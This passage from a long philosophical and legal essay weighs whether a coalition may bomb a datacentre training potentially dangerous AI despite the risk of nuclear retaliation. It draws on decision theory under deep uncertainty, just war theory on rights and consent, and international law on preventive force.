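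Gardiner applies his principle only to "realistic" outcomes, since otherwise governments would have to guard against every imaginable disaster. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that others call this an "anti-paranoia requirement". With this restriction, the principle would favour restraint if extinction by AI were fanciful and the owner's threat credible, and it might favour the strike if the threat were an obvious bluff. But people disagree about how realistic each danger is, and Sunstein points out that someone who can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic already has a view of its probability.

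Sunstein's own approach is more flexible. In *Maximin* (2020) he calls the rule terrible for regulation in general but attractive in some circumstances. The later essay has regulators ask how bad the worst case is compared with other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. They can often answer both questions without knowing any probabilities. He warns against eliminating a worst case when doing so would impose high risks or create uncertain ones. The strike would do both, and it wouldn't eliminate the worst case either, since most of the danger from AI might remain. His approach therefore gives the strike little support, though it doesn't show that restraint is right. Since both options could end in extinction, the coalition has to know whether extinction is more likely with the strike or with restraint.

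The principle is more useful for steps taken before a strike. Chip controls and inspections can be expensive, but they are much less likely to start a war, so they come closer to Gardiner's safe option. Someone could still argue that they sacrifice more than a little. Sunstein thinks that eliminating the worst cases from AI would forfeit extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A supporter of the moratorium might respond to that loss as Gardiner did to the cost of cutting emissions. *There is no core to precaution* criticises Gardiner for looking for a single rule, and points to the varied precautions people take in navigation. A captain in fog slows down and posts a lookout without first working out which collision would be worst. Similarly, the coalition could set up a hotline with the owner and offer to help inspect the system.

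Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, separates two reasons for giving worst cases more attention. Ambiguity aversion means deciding pessimistically because the probabilities are unclear. Risk avoidance means giving extra weight to worse outcomes even when the probabilities are clear, and Buchak thinks it is the better foundation for precaution. The two can favour opposite choices here. In the worked example, pessimism about unclear probabilities favoured restraint, but giving extra weight to extinction, the worst outcome, may favour the strike. If extinction counted for ten times as much as a nuclear exchange instead of four times, a strike with a 20 per cent escalation risk would have to reduce the risk of extinction by only 2 percentage points instead of 5.

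Any rule the coalition adopts will cover dangers other than AI. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society facing several possible catastrophes can't judge them one at a time, because preventing all of them may not be worth the cost even if preventing each one is. A coalition that would accept a 5 per cent escalation risk to stop a datacentre might reason the same way about a laboratory that could leak an engineered virus, so it should add up the risk of nuclear war across every action the rule would allow.

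Deep uncertainty can also be a reason to wait. Sunstein notes that uncertainty can become measurable risk over time, though delay has its own drawbacks. A coalition that holds back this month can still bomb the datacentre next month, when its intelligence may be better, but it can't undo a strike. This argument is good while the datacentre is half-built but gets weaker as the first training run approaches, because after that run a strike may destroy only the chips and leave copies of the system elsewhere.

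### Cluelessness about the long run

The ranges in the worked example covered deaths from one nuclear exchange and one extinction. Going to war or not would also affect nearly everything that came later. Philosophers call the difficulty of judging such effects cluelessness. Stewart cites an example discussed by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in which someone saves a child from drowning in the Danube who might grow up to commit mass atrocities.

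In a 2016 paper, the philosopher Hilary Greaves argues that cases like this needn't trouble us much. The child might just as easily grow up to prevent an atrocity, and since we have no reason to expect one outcome over the other, the two possibilities cancel out. She is more worried by what she calls complex cluelessness, where we have reasons to expect large effects in both directions but no clear way to weigh them.

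An airstrike fits that description. It would set a precedent for preventive force that later governments might cite to justify attacking reactors, laboratories or one another. It might also establish that states can enforce limits on dangerous technology, which could prevent several later disasters. The target's owner might move its research into secret military sites, or a frightened public might make its government stop the research. None of these effects is a remote coincidence, and we can't assume they cancel out just because nobody can measure them. Restraint has similar effects, since a coalition that gives way to a nuclear threat also sets a precedent.

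In a 2021 paper, Mogensen considered a rule on which an option is acceptable unless some alternative has a higher expected value under every reasonable set of probabilities. Long-run effects are so uncertain that the rule excludes almost no options once they are taken seriously. He argued that this threatens even the common view among effective altruists that some causes deserve priority over others. In the worked example, the rule permits both the strike and restraint.

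That permission doesn't show that a strike would be proportionate. On McMahan's view, the harm prevented must be substantially greater than the harm done to people who are not liable to be harmed. If the coalition can't tell whether a strike would do more good than harm, it can't claim that the strike would do substantially more good. A donor who can't tell which of two charities is better may pick either, but a strike needs more justification because it would kill people.

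Cluelessness badly weakens an argument for the strike that rests on 10¹⁶ future lives, because that argument depends entirely on how the strike affects events over centuries. It is less of a problem for an argument based on the 8 billion people now alive. If the owner's AI would kill them all within a few years, their deaths would be no more remote than deaths in a nuclear war.

### Does acting reveal a probability anyway?

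Bayesians, who understand probability as degree of belief, reply that the coalition must either strike or hold back, and that either way it acts as if it had assigned probabilities. The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction on these grounds. Following the statistician Leonard Savage, he held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event.

With the death tolls used here, a coalition that strikes is acting as if the escalation risk were less than four times the reduction in extinction risk, and one that holds back is acting as if it were more. On the Bayesian view, a coalition that refuses to state the probabilities is still making this judgement but hiding it from criticism.

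Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, but that the dogs still don't know the odds. He quotes the philosopher Jon Elster, who observed that one could get a political scientist to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, and asked whether anyone would act on the number. The choice also reveals very little. If the coalition is maximising expected value, a decision to strike shows which side of the four-to-one line it is on, but is consistent with a p of 1 per cent or 90 per cent. A government that followed minimax regret, however, might strike without believing anything about the ratio.

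Some choices don't fit any set of probabilities. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, described two urns of a hundred balls each. The first holds fifty red and fifty black, and the second holds red and black in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. If their choices revealed probabilities, they would have to think that red and black each had less than a 50 per cent chance of coming out of the second urn, which is impossible because the two chances must add up to 100 per cent. A Bayesian can call these preferences irrational, but only by claiming that choices should reveal probabilities, rather than that they always do.

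Bayesians have a better argument against the rules for ranges, which is that the limits of a range are guesses too. An adviser who says that p is between 0.1 and 40 per cent is claiming to know that it isn't 45, and the evidence for that limit is no better than the evidence for a single estimate of 10. The verdicts in the worked example changed with the limits, so they still depended on guesswork. Ministers can at least see from a range how far their advisers disagree, which they couldn't see from a single figure.

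The coalition can use part of the Bayesian reply without trusting any one estimate. Before acting, it could state the ratio its decision implies. If it meant to bomb the datacentre on expected-value grounds, it would be claiming that the strike would lower the risk of extinction by at least one percentage point for every four points it added to the risk of escalation. Its own generals and computer scientists could say whether they believed that.

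## May a state expose people who have not consented to a risk of nuclear war?

Most of the people a nuclear exchange would kill, unlike the coalition's own generals and scientists, would have no chance to challenge the coalition's estimates of the odds before it struck. They live in the owner's cities or in countries that take no part in the dispute. Many just war theorists think these people's rights limit what the coalition may do to them, even when the expected benefits of a strike outweigh the expected harms.

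Suppose a raid would lower the risk that AI causes human extinction from 10 per cent to 8 per cent, but carry a 5 per cent risk of a nuclear exchange that kills 2 billion people. These figures are invented and rather favourable to the raid. If we count only people now alive, the raid would in expectation save 160 million lives and cause 100 million deaths, so anyone who simply adds up harms would launch it.

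### Why a plain sum is not enough

McMahan's standard for a lesser evil rules out comparing only the number of lives lost and saved. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, he applies it to a person whose self-defence against an attacker would kill a bystander. Dying would be about as bad for the bystander as for the defender, so the defence would be disproportionate. A comparison of numbers alone would permit killing the bystander if that saved two people.

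The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) bases this standard on the bystander's right to life, which she keeps even when something else outweighs it. For the same reason, many people think that anyone harmed in this way deserves compensation, though compensation would mean little after a nuclear exchange that had killed 2 billion people. Some philosophers add that people harmed in this way may resist by force. If so, a neutral country downwind of the likely fallout might be entitled to shoot down the coalition's bombers.

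Nearly all of those people would be in the bystander's position. McMahan writes in *Comment on "Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War"* that even the philosopher Seth Lazar, whose work tries to explain how fighting a war can be permissible, accepts that few if any civilians are liable to be killed. The raid saves only 1.6 lives for each one lost, whereas in the standard example of a justified lesser evil, someone diverts a runaway trolley and kills one person to save five.

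### Rights and risk

The coalition would be taking a 5 per cent chance of causing 2 billion deaths, which is different from killing that many people outright. A right against every action that might kill someone would forbid driving. The philosopher Jonathan Quong argues that people have no right that others refrain from careful driving, because allowing it brings such large benefits. His argument is most convincing when the people in danger share the benefits and the danger is small. The raid's danger isn't small, since a 5 per cent chance of an exchange that would kill a quarter of humanity gives the average person a 1.25 per cent chance of dying in it.

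*In dubious battle* (Lazar 2018) considers two ways of accounting for rights under uncertainty. One sets a threshold of confidence, like the criminal courts' "beyond a reasonable doubt". The other builds rights into decision theory, so that a possible wrong is weighted by both its gravity and its probability. Lazar thinks the first faces insurmountable obstacles and the second is much more promising.

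A threshold of certainty is a poor fit for the datacentre case. A court can insist on near-certainty because letting a guilty person go is usually a tolerable mistake, but leaving a lethal datacentre alone could kill everyone. A threshold also doesn't account for how much the raid would achieve. A coalition that was 99 per cent sure of the danger would meet the threshold even if bombing the building delayed the owner by only a week.

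On the decision-theoretic approach, the coalition could give more weight to each death it risks causing than to each death it hopes to prevent. The raid is proportionate if the two count equally, but it is not if each death the coalition risks causing counts five times as much, because the raid would then have to lower the risk of extinction by 6.25 percentage points.

The weight of a death may also depend on how likely it was. In *Risky Killing*, Lazar (2017) imagines a demolition worker, Allie, who blows up a building and kills a man trapped inside. In one version, she had checked the building and the chance that it was occupied was 1 per cent. In another, she had heard a voice and the chance was 80 per cent. Lazar argues that the second killing is the more serious wrong because Allie showed less respect for the man's life and made his survival depend more on luck, which deprived him of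 security. If so, a raid with a 20 per cent escalation risk would be more than four times as hard to justify as one with a 5 per cent risk, because each death would weigh more as well as being more likely.

### What if the coalition is sincere but wrong?

Suppose the coalition bombs the datacentre because it believes the datacentre would otherwise kill everyone, and the owner retaliates with nuclear weapons. The datacentre was in fact harmless. Lazar distinguishes between judging an act by all the facts, by the evidence the agent had, and by what the agent believed.

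The raid was grossly disproportionate when judged by the facts, since it led to 2 billion deaths and prevented none. It was proportionate when judged by the coalition's beliefs, because the coalition expected to save 8 billion people. Whether it was proportionate when judged by the evidence depends on how the coalition reached its belief. The raid might have been proportionate if several intelligence services and many independent scientists had examined the project and agreed, but not if the coalition had relied on one defector's story.

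A standard based on belief alone gives the most credulous governments the most freedom to strike. The factual standard can't guide a decision, because nobody knows the relevant facts in time. Under that standard, most reasonable precautions against a 10 per cent risk would also be wrong, since nine times out of ten there would have been nothing to prevent. The evidence-relative standard is therefore the best one for deciding whether to strike, though the facts still affect what the coalition owes its victims afterwards.

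Good evidence doesn't remove every complaint against a mistaken defender. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a homeowner who takes aim at a stranded motorist because she mistakes him for his identical twin, an escaped murderer. She isn't to blame for her mistake, but on one influential view she has taken a moral gamble, and if it goes wrong, it is fairer for her to suffer than for him, so he may defend himself. By the same reasoning, the owner of a harmless datacentre would be allowed to shoot down bombers sent to destroy it, even if their pilots had excellent reasons for thinking they were saving the world. Critics find this unfair to someone who has good evidence that she *must* act, such as a parent protecting a child. The coalition's leaders might raise the same objection, citing their duty to their citizens.

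Whether the engineers are liable to attack also depends on what they know. McMahan thinks a man isn't liable if a terrorist has secretly wired his phone to a bomb, because he has no reason to suspect that making a call would hurt anyone. Engineers who had never heard a serious argument that their system was dangerous would be in much the same position. The coalition can change that by showing them its evidence, which is a good reason to publish as much of it as possible before using force.

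### How strong must the evidence be?

Writers on war disagreed centuries ago about how certain a threat must be to justify preventive war. The jurist Hugo Grotius allowed it only where a state had "moral certainty" of a future attack (Dipert 2006, *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*). Emmerich de Vattel thought the right to forestall a danger grew with its probability and seriousness (quoted in Blum and Luban 2014, *Unsatisfying Wars*). A 10 per cent chance of extinction fails Grotius's test but could easily pass Vattel's, as could a far smaller chance.

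Dipert is closer to Grotius. He thinks preventive war is sometimes permissible, but only if the evidence makes the threat "all but certain" and the state has good reason to trust its sources, based on how often they have been right before. He would lower the standard slightly for a nation facing total destruction, but a "somewhat likely" threat would still not be enough. The coalition does not meet the first requirement if its estimate is 10 per cent. It would struggle to meet the second even if its estimate were 95 per cent, because nobody has a record of correctly predicting what superintelligence does.

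In a 2004 article, the philosopher David Luban favoured a general rule against preventive war, with a narrow exception for a state threatened by a violent rogue regime. He doubted that governments would judge their own cases fairly, and Dipert quotes his fear that allowing preventive war would make wars "frequent and too routine". In the datacentre case, Luban's exception would apply only if the owner had something like a record of aggression as well as a powerful machine, and a reckless developer may have no such record.

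Dipert answered with computer simulations in which two players fought or kept the peace over thousands of rounds. Some strategies that included preventive attacks led to less total destruction than simple retaliation. But when much more than about 10 per cent of preventive attacks were mistaken, destruction increased for both sides. Dipert therefore suggests that a state should be right roughly nine times in ten, though he warns that the figure is very sensitive to the assumptions. The figure is a poor guide to the datacentre case because both players survived every round and could learn from experience, whereas no state would survive human extinction and many might not survive a nuclear exchange.

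A defender of the raid can also argue that the coalition needs to be certain only about the risk. If a man points a revolver with one of its ten chambers loaded at a crowd, we may stop him because we are sure that he is imposing a 10 per cent risk, even if we aren't sure that he will kill anyone. This is a good objection to requiring near-certainty of harm. But we know the revolver's odds because we can count its chambers, while the coalition has only contested estimates of the risk from the datacentre. And although we may shoot the gunman, we may not throw a grenade into the crowd to stop him.

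Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and Imminence*, would hold the coalition to a stricter standard because the owner isn't about to attack. He thinks the law of self-defence is rightly harsh on attackers, but only once an attack is under way or imminent. An attack can be under way long before it does harm, as with a ray gun that takes ten years to kill. Starting a training run might count as an attack if the owner meant to hurt someone, but finishing a building would not. Steinhoff accepts that force against a more distant threat can be justified, but he thinks the target may then fight back. The owner could therefore defend its datacentre, though this wouldn't entitle it to destroy cities.

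*Just Strike* (Huntsman 2018), a master's thesis by an American air force officer, says a commander must justifiably believe three things before striking first: that an unjust aggressor is poised to attack, that the last chance to stop it is about to pass, and that striking is part of a proportionate strategy. Just before the first training run, the coalition might justifiably believe that its last chance was about to pass, but hardly that an unjust aggressor was poised to attack. Huntsman also mentions a much looser standard. Vice President Dick Cheney held that if there was a 1 per cent chance that Pakistan was helping al-Qaeda build a weapon of mass destruction, the United States should respond as if it were certain. A coalition that reasoned this way about AI would also have to treat a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war as certain.

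### How much risk must a state tolerate?

Even strong evidence of a risk doesn't show that a state may use force to remove it. *Risking aggression* argues that preventive war fails the proportionality test, and that states must accept the risk of being attacked for the sake of global peace. This is reasonable advice about ordinary aggression, which most nations survive, but it is much harder to accept if the danger is extinction.

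Blum and Luban offer a less absolute standard. They mainly discuss when a state must stop fighting, but they regard the question of when it may start a preventive war as the mirror image. They argue that life always involves some danger, so no state may demand zero risk, least of all by moving its risk onto foreigners. They propose a "morally legitimate bearable risk", a level at which people can lead decent lives without constant fear of violence. A state that has reached this level may not make itself safer by raising the risk to innocent outsiders above it. If the outsiders are already above it, the state may not increase their risk further.

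A 10 per cent chance of extinction over twenty years looks numerically unbearable, since it is about one in 200 a year, forty times the one-in-8,000 homicide risk that Blum and Luban cite for Americans. But they judge bearability by how much a danger disrupts everyday life, and their examples are bombs in cafés and drones overhead. The risk of extinction from AI disrupts everyday life very little unless the extinction happens, so it could wrongly count as bearable under their test. The standard should consider the size of a danger as well as the fear it causes.

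They also suggest a check on a government's motives. If it demands far more protection from foreign enemies than from disease or crime, it may be favouring the option whose burdens fall on other people. The coalition's members could apply this check by asking what they have given up themselves. A government that won't close its own laboratories or pay for better protection against pandemics has a weak claim that a similar risk abroad justifies war.

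### Would everyone rationally accept the smaller risk?

The best reply to these objections is that the owner is already imposing a risk on everyone without their consent. If it proceeds despite a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, Lazar's reasoning about the demolition worker implies that the owner values everyone's survival at no more than ten times whatever it hopes to gain. The raid would expose people to another danger in order to reduce the first. We would let a rescuer blast open a wall to reach unconscious people in a burning building, even if the blast might kill them. The people at risk from AI might likewise accept the raid if they thought clearly about it.

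Blum and Luban use a "veil of ignorance" that can make this more exact. Behind it, people judge which risks would be bearable without knowing where in the world they will live. Someone with an equal chance of being anyone on Earth would face 1.25 percentage points more risk from nuclear war and 2 points less from AI, so the raid would be in that person's interest. But this calculation again only adds up the harms. The veil hides who would die, and people in the targeted cities would object that it would be them.

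Once they know where they live, their interests differ. Let d be a person's own chance of dying if an exchange happens. The raid makes that person safer, roughly, if p × r is greater than q × d. Since p × r is 2 per cent and q is 5 per cent, the raid is in the interest of anyone whose d is below 40 per cent. A farmer in a neutral country with plenty of food might have a d of 10 per cent and would gain. A family in a poor neutral country that imports most of its grain would lose, because neutrality gives little protection from famine and each member's d might be 60 per cent.

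Suppose a billion people, mostly in likely target areas, have an 80 per cent chance of dying if there is a nuclear war (d). For such a war to kill 2 billion people in total, the other 7 billion must have an average d of about 17 per cent. The raid raises the first group's overall risk of death by 2 percentage points, which adds 20 million expected deaths, and lowers the second group's by about 1.1 points, which prevents about 80 million. Even if we set aside the rights of everyone who gains on balance, the raid saves only four people for each person it sacrifices. That ratio is better than 1.6 to one, but worse than in the trolley case and far below McMahan's illustrative twenty to one.

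The argument also has trouble with people who doubt the threat. For someone with the average d of 25 per cent, the raid is worthwhile only if the prior risk from AI is above 6.25 per cent. The median AI researcher in the latest survey, who put the risk at 10 per cent, could accept it. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament, who put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, would refuse. The coalition could say that sceptics would agree if they knew the truth, but it would then be inferring their consent from its own estimate of the risk.

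If the raid only delays AI, it helps some age groups and harms others. Suppose the owner's system has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone in two years, and the raid postpones that danger by five years without reducing it. If the raid also creates a 1.25 per cent chance of dying in a nuclear exchange, a child with seventy-five years left would lose about four months of expected life. Someone with eight years left would gain about five months, because the delay covers most of their remaining time. The child has a good reason to refuse unless researchers use the delay to make AI safer.

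Finally, the people killed in a nuclear exchange would have died anyway only if AI was going to cause extinction. On Yudkowsky's view, nearly all of them would have, but if the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, most would probably have lived. Presumed consent is also usually reserved for people who can't be asked. A doctor may rely on it to treat an unconscious patient, but not one who is awake and says no. The coalition has had time for diplomacy and sanctions, so it has also had time to ask other countries whether they accept the risk.

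### Could shared authorisation stand in for consent?

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a procedure for preventive force in 2004. A state would have to present its evidence to the UN Security Council before using force. Afterwards, an impartial body would investigate whether the evidence had been sound. States that had attacked without good reason would face penalties, and states that had opposed a justified attack could have to bear some of the costs. If the Council failed to act, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies.

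Such a procedure would improve the coalition's evidence, whether or not it amounted to consent. Dipert thinks international approval matters morally for this reason alone. If a government can't persuade like-minded nations, particularly ones with their own intelligence services, it probably hasn't met the standard of proof. McMahan has proposed a similar procedure, in which a court or expert body would judge whether wars are just and soldiers could rely on its judgement. Blum and Luban doubt that such a body could establish the facts quickly enough in a war zone, but it would have more time to investigate a datacentre that was still being built.

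Accountability before the strike would work better than accountability after it. Inspectors could search Iraq for weapons after the 2003 invasion, but searching a destroyed datacentre could not prove that its AI would have killed everyone. Inspectors could check only narrower claims, such as how many chips the datacentre held and whether its owner had rejected a fair offer of inspection. The penalties would also fail in the cases that matter most. No reparations could make up for a large nuclear exchange, and if the Council blocked the strike and the AI then killed everyone, nobody would be left to hold the Council's members responsible.

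The proposal also relies on institutions that might not suit this dispute. If the owner is a permanent member of the Security Council, it can veto the strike. A coalition led by the United States and China, as in the draft treaty, could hardly appeal to a group of democracies. It could instead seek approval from a large majority of neutral states, giving special weight to those most exposed to fallout and famine. Their vote would be much better evidence of what their people accept than a guess about what those people would rationally choose. Some citizens would disagree with their governments, so the vote wouldn't show that each person consents, but people routinely accept binding public decisions about risk made this way.

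The owner's civilians are the hardest to include, because they would probably face the greatest danger and their government would vote against the strike. Other countries can't waive these civilians' rights, so the coalition would still have to meet McMahan's standard for their deaths.

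## Does international law have a method for comparing risks?

A vote by neutral governments would show whether they accept the risks of a raid, but each government would first need a way to judge those risks. Proportionality is a legal condition as well as a moral one, so international law is a natural place to look for a method. The International Court of Justice came closest to addressing the coalition's problem in 1996, when it answered the UN General Assembly's question about nuclear weapons.

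### The 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons

The International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) considers whether international law ever permits a state to threaten or use nuclear weapons. Some states argued that proportionality rules out any use, even in self-defence, because nuclear exchanges are very likely to escalate and the danger of devastation is too extreme for any nuclear response to be proportionate.

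The Court neither accepted nor refuted this argument. It saw no need "to embark upon the quantification of such risks", or to ask whether some small nuclear weapons are precise enough to limit them. It said that proportionality might not rule out nuclear weapons in every case of self-defence, but that a state that believes its nuclear response would be proportionate must bear in mind the "profound risks" of these weapons.

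This gives critics of the airstrike some support. The Court treated the danger of devastation as relevant to proportionality itself, which is hard to reconcile with the functional test because that test ignores side effects. The Court was discussing states that might use nuclear weapons, so its remark applies directly to the owner's retaliation and only by analogy to a conventional raid. The analogy seems fair, because the Court was worried about destruction that nobody can contain in space or time, and a nuclear war is no easier to contain if it starts with a conventional bomb.

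The Court also said it must consider the damage nuclear weapons could do to future generations. It didn't say how much weight that damage should get, so a lawyer could cite the opinion to support giving future people some weight, but not to support multiplying by 10¹⁶.

The judges split seven to seven on the central question, and the president's casting vote decided it. The Court concluded that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but it could not say whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake. It therefore gave no answer for the case most like the coalition's, in which survival is weighed against a nuclear catastrophe.

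The British judge Rosalyn Higgins objected that the Court had never systematically applied the law to nuclear weapons (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Higgins*, 1996). In her view, proportionality in self-defence limits a response to what is needed to repel the attack, but the response need not resemble the attack. She was stricter about the separate rule on single attacks. If destroying a military target would cause massive civilian casualties, she thought the attack could be justified only if the military advantage concerned the survival of a state or the prevention of vast suffering among its own people, and there was no other way to eliminate the target.

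Her standard ranks harms, since it allows survival to outweigh enormous numbers of civilian deaths. But it doesn't specify how the coalition should treat a 10 per cent risk. A government could say that survival is at stake whenever extinction is possible, or only when it is likely, and the verdict on a raid might depend on which reading it chose.

Christopher Weeramantry, a Sri Lankan judge, thought no use of nuclear weapons could ever be lawful. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry*, he argued that proportionality involves measurement, and that "one can measure only the measurable". He cited Robert McNamara, a former American defence secretary, who found it inconceivable that a limited nuclear war would stay limited. Weeramantry thought an attacked state could not fine-tune its response amid the confusion, and that no nation may risk destroying civilisation for its own benefit.

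That last principle also counts against the owner, who is risking civilisation for national advantage if its AI could kill everyone. The coalition could add that it is acting for humanity's benefit, which Weeramantry's wording leaves open. His argument about measurement applies to both dangers, because extinction is at least as hard to measure as nuclear war. He took this as a reason to prohibit nuclear weapons altogether, but the coalition can't use it that way because it faces an unmeasurable loss whether it strikes or not.

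### Threats

The opinion also deals with announcements like the one Yudkowsky wanted. The International Court of Justice held that threatening force is illegal if using that force would be illegal. One of its examples was a state that threatens another to make it follow or abandon a certain political or economic path. A warning that the coalition will bomb any large computing cluster looks similar, although the coalition would say it is acting in self-defence.

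Under the Court's rule, the coalition may threaten the raid if the raid itself would be lawful. It may not threaten a disproportionate raid, even if the threat is a bluff and would almost certainly work. Someone comparing expected values might disagree. If the coalition is secretly bluffing and the threat has a 95 per cent chance of stopping the owner without a shot, the threat may do a great deal of good even though carrying it out would be wrong.

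The same rule applies to the owner's threat of nuclear retaliation. The Court said that a deterrent threat is unlawful if carrying it out would necessarily violate the requirement of necessity or proportionality. Destroying cities in response to a raid on one building would almost certainly do so. The coalition could argue that the threat is illegal, but that wouldn't make the owner less likely to carry it out.

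### Thresholds and proof

Lawyers usually don't estimate probabilities when deciding whether a state may use force. They ask whether an armed attack has occurred or, on a common but disputed view, whether one is imminent. The classic account of imminence comes from US Secretary of State Daniel Webster, after British forces crossed from Canada in 1837 and destroyed the steamer *Caroline*. Webster held that the need for self-defence must be overwhelming and leave no choice of means and no time to deliberate.

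The political scientist Michael Doyle, a former adviser to UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, looked for cases that met this very demanding standard. In a talk published as the Carnegie Council's *Striking First* (2008), he said he had found only one that came close. In that case, the Netherlands acted against Japan on 8 December 1941, before Japan could attack it.

Imminence partly stands in for probability. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook, places the possible justifications for striking first on a scale of time. Anticipatory self-defence is at one end and requires a state to be virtually certain who will attack, when and where. Preventive self-defence is at the other end and requires no such certainty. Its supporters stress the size of the threat instead.

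A threshold of this kind does not depend on how much is at stake. A state may use force against an attack that is certain to kill fifty soldiers tomorrow, but not against a 10 per cent chance that everyone will die in five years. This looks perverse if only expected deaths matter. The advantage is that the threshold relies on evidence other governments can often see, such as troops massing on a border, rather than on a probability, which they can't.

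Courts also require claims to meet a standard of proof. In the *Oil Platforms* case, which the International Court of Justice decided in 2003, the United States had destroyed Iranian platforms in the Gulf and claimed self-defence, partly because a mine had damaged one of its warships. The judges found the evidence that Iran had laid the mine highly suggestive but not conclusive, and rejected the claim. They added that the American operation would have been disproportionate even if Iran had laid it, because the mine had not sunk the ship or killed anyone.

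A calculation of expected harm might treat highly suggestive evidence as an 80 per cent probability, but the Court gave it no weight because it fell short of proof. The Court did not say exactly how much proof it required, and Higgins criticised this omission in a separate opinion. Many scholars favour "clear and convincing" evidence, which is more than a bare probability but less than the certainty criminal courts demand.

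These standards suit questions about the past, such as who laid a mine. They help much less with the datacentre, where the dispute is about what a machine will do once it is built. The Court has also never decided whether a state may defend itself against an imminent attack. In a 2005 case between Congo and Uganda, it said that self-defence doesn't extend to protecting "perceived security interests" beyond the strict limits of Article 51, and that a worried state can go to the Security Council.

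The Security Council is free of most of these limits. It can identify a threat to peace and authorise force long before any attack if nine of its fifteen members agree and no permanent member vetoes. Even a state acting in self-defence must report to it immediately. But the Council has no agreed test for deciding when prevention is justified. Doyle thought this was one of its two main faults, along with sometimes failing to act when it should have.

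In 2004, a panel appointed by Kofi Annan proposed five criteria for using force. The last is close to what the coalition needs: whether the consequences of acting are likely to be worse than those of not acting. Governments declined to adopt the criteria at a UN summit the following year. *Jus Ad Bellum in the Age of WMD Proliferation* (2008) notes that the panel saw no need to rewrite or reinterpret the right of self-defence. The panel meant the comparison to guide the Security Council, so a state acting alone couldn't rely on it.

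### Proposals to count expected harm

Some American scholars wanted to replace imminence with an explicit comparison of risks. In *Using Force* (2004), John Yoo, who had worked in the Justice Department under President George W. Bush, proposed a more flexible standard based on the magnitude of the possible harm and the probability of an attack. He argued that lawyers had borrowed imminence from criminal law, where it applies to individuals who can call the police, and that it makes little sense between states. He wanted to judge force by how much it would help or harm the stability of the international system.

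If probability and magnitude can fully make up for each other, Yoo's standard has no lower limit on probability. Suppose a 90 per cent chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people, or 900 expected deaths, is enough to justify force. A one-in-eight-million chance of killing all 8 billion people would then justify force too, because it comes to 1,000 expected deaths. To avoid this, the standard would need a minimum probability, which would bring back a threshold like the one Yoo wanted to relax.

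In *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum*, Eric Posner and Alan Sykes (2005) used a formal model of states' decisions to use force against "rogue" states. They argued that, under certain conditions, it may be proper to extend self-defence to pre-emptive attacks. They also considered collective security and the role of the Security Council. Their argument does not justify preventive force in general. The coalition would have to show that the owner is the kind of state they had in mind, and a government that trains dangerous AI in good faith may not be.

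The judge Richard Posner, Eric Posner's father, gave the plainest version in *Preventive War* (2004). He argued that imminence should not be an absolute condition and that a rational government compares the costs and benefits of war to the nation. In his numerical example, there is a 50 per cent chance that an adversary will attack once it has finished arming, and the attack would cost the victim 100, so the expected cost is 50. The victim can lower the expected cost to 20 by spending 15 on extra defences, for a total of 35. A preventive strike now would remove the threat completely and is justified because it would cost only 5, which is less than 35.

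Posner's conclusion depends mainly on two of these assumptions, that the strike always succeeds and that the adversary never hits back. If the strike removed only half the threat, the total cost would be 22.5 (5 plus half of 35), which is still less than 35. If it also had a 20 per cent chance of provoking a war that cost 200, the total would rise by 40 to 62.5, and the strike would no longer be justified. Even a strike that removed the whole threat would be unjustified if the chance of such a war were above 15 per cent.

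Posner also counts only harm to the nation that strikes. The coalition could therefore ignore famine in Brazil and deaths in the owner's cities, which are most of the harm that just war theorists want it to consider. Counting harm to everyone would fix this, but it would lead back to the expected-value comparison that the coalition has already tried.

Posner's historical example is Hitler's reoccupation of the Rhineland in 1936. He thinks that if France and Britain had invaded Germany in response, Hitler would probably have fallen and the Second World War would not have happened. He may be right, but we know what that invasion would have prevented only because we know what Hitler did next, and a minister in 1936 would have had to guess.

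Doyle proposed four standards but did not turn them into a formula. Wachter summarises them in *Doyle Addresses Issue of preemptive Strikes in New Book*. "Lethality" is the expected loss of life and goods if nobody removes the threat, and "likelihood" is the chance of an attack. "Legitimacy" covers proportionality, the use of minimum force and consultation with other states. "Legality" covers compliance with existing law, including going to the Security Council and holding a public inquiry if a state acts alone.

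The threat from the datacentre ranks very high on lethality, but its likelihood is disputed. To judge likelihood, Doyle would look at behaviour, such as manifest hostile intent, active preparations and a refusal to give guarantees. The owner is refusing guarantees, but it may not intend to hurt anyone, and an accident would involve no intent. Doyle also considers whether the threatening state has broken the law. A moratorium binds only the states that join it, so the owner may have broken no rule by building. Doyle told his audience that the standards were "not a recipe", and they include no rule for how much lethality can compensate for weakness on the other three.

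He approves of the American blockade of Cuba in 1962 as justifiable prevention but thinks an invasion would not have been justifiable. He bases the distinction on law and proportionality, since a blockade intrudes much less on another state. Kennedy himself thought the chance of war was high, which shows that a mild measure can still be very dangerous. An airstrike on one building is also much milder than an invasion, but the coalition would still need to weigh what might follow.

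Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, stayed closer to existing law. In principles he published in 2012, he kept the requirement of imminence but listed several factors for judging it, including the probability of an attack, its likely scale, and whether the state will have a later chance to act with less harm to others. Under his principles, a state can sometimes act without knowing where an attack will take place, if it has a reasonable and objective basis for believing one is imminent.

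Bethlehem wrote about attacks by armed groups such as al-Qaeda, which hide their preparations and have usually struck before, whereas the datacentre's owner is a state that hasn't attacked anybody. His factor about later opportunities still helps the coalition, because it gives legal support to the case for waiting while the datacentre is half-built. But Bethlehem doesn't say how much each factor should count, and his list doesn't include nuclear retaliation.

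### Pretext, guesswork and imitation

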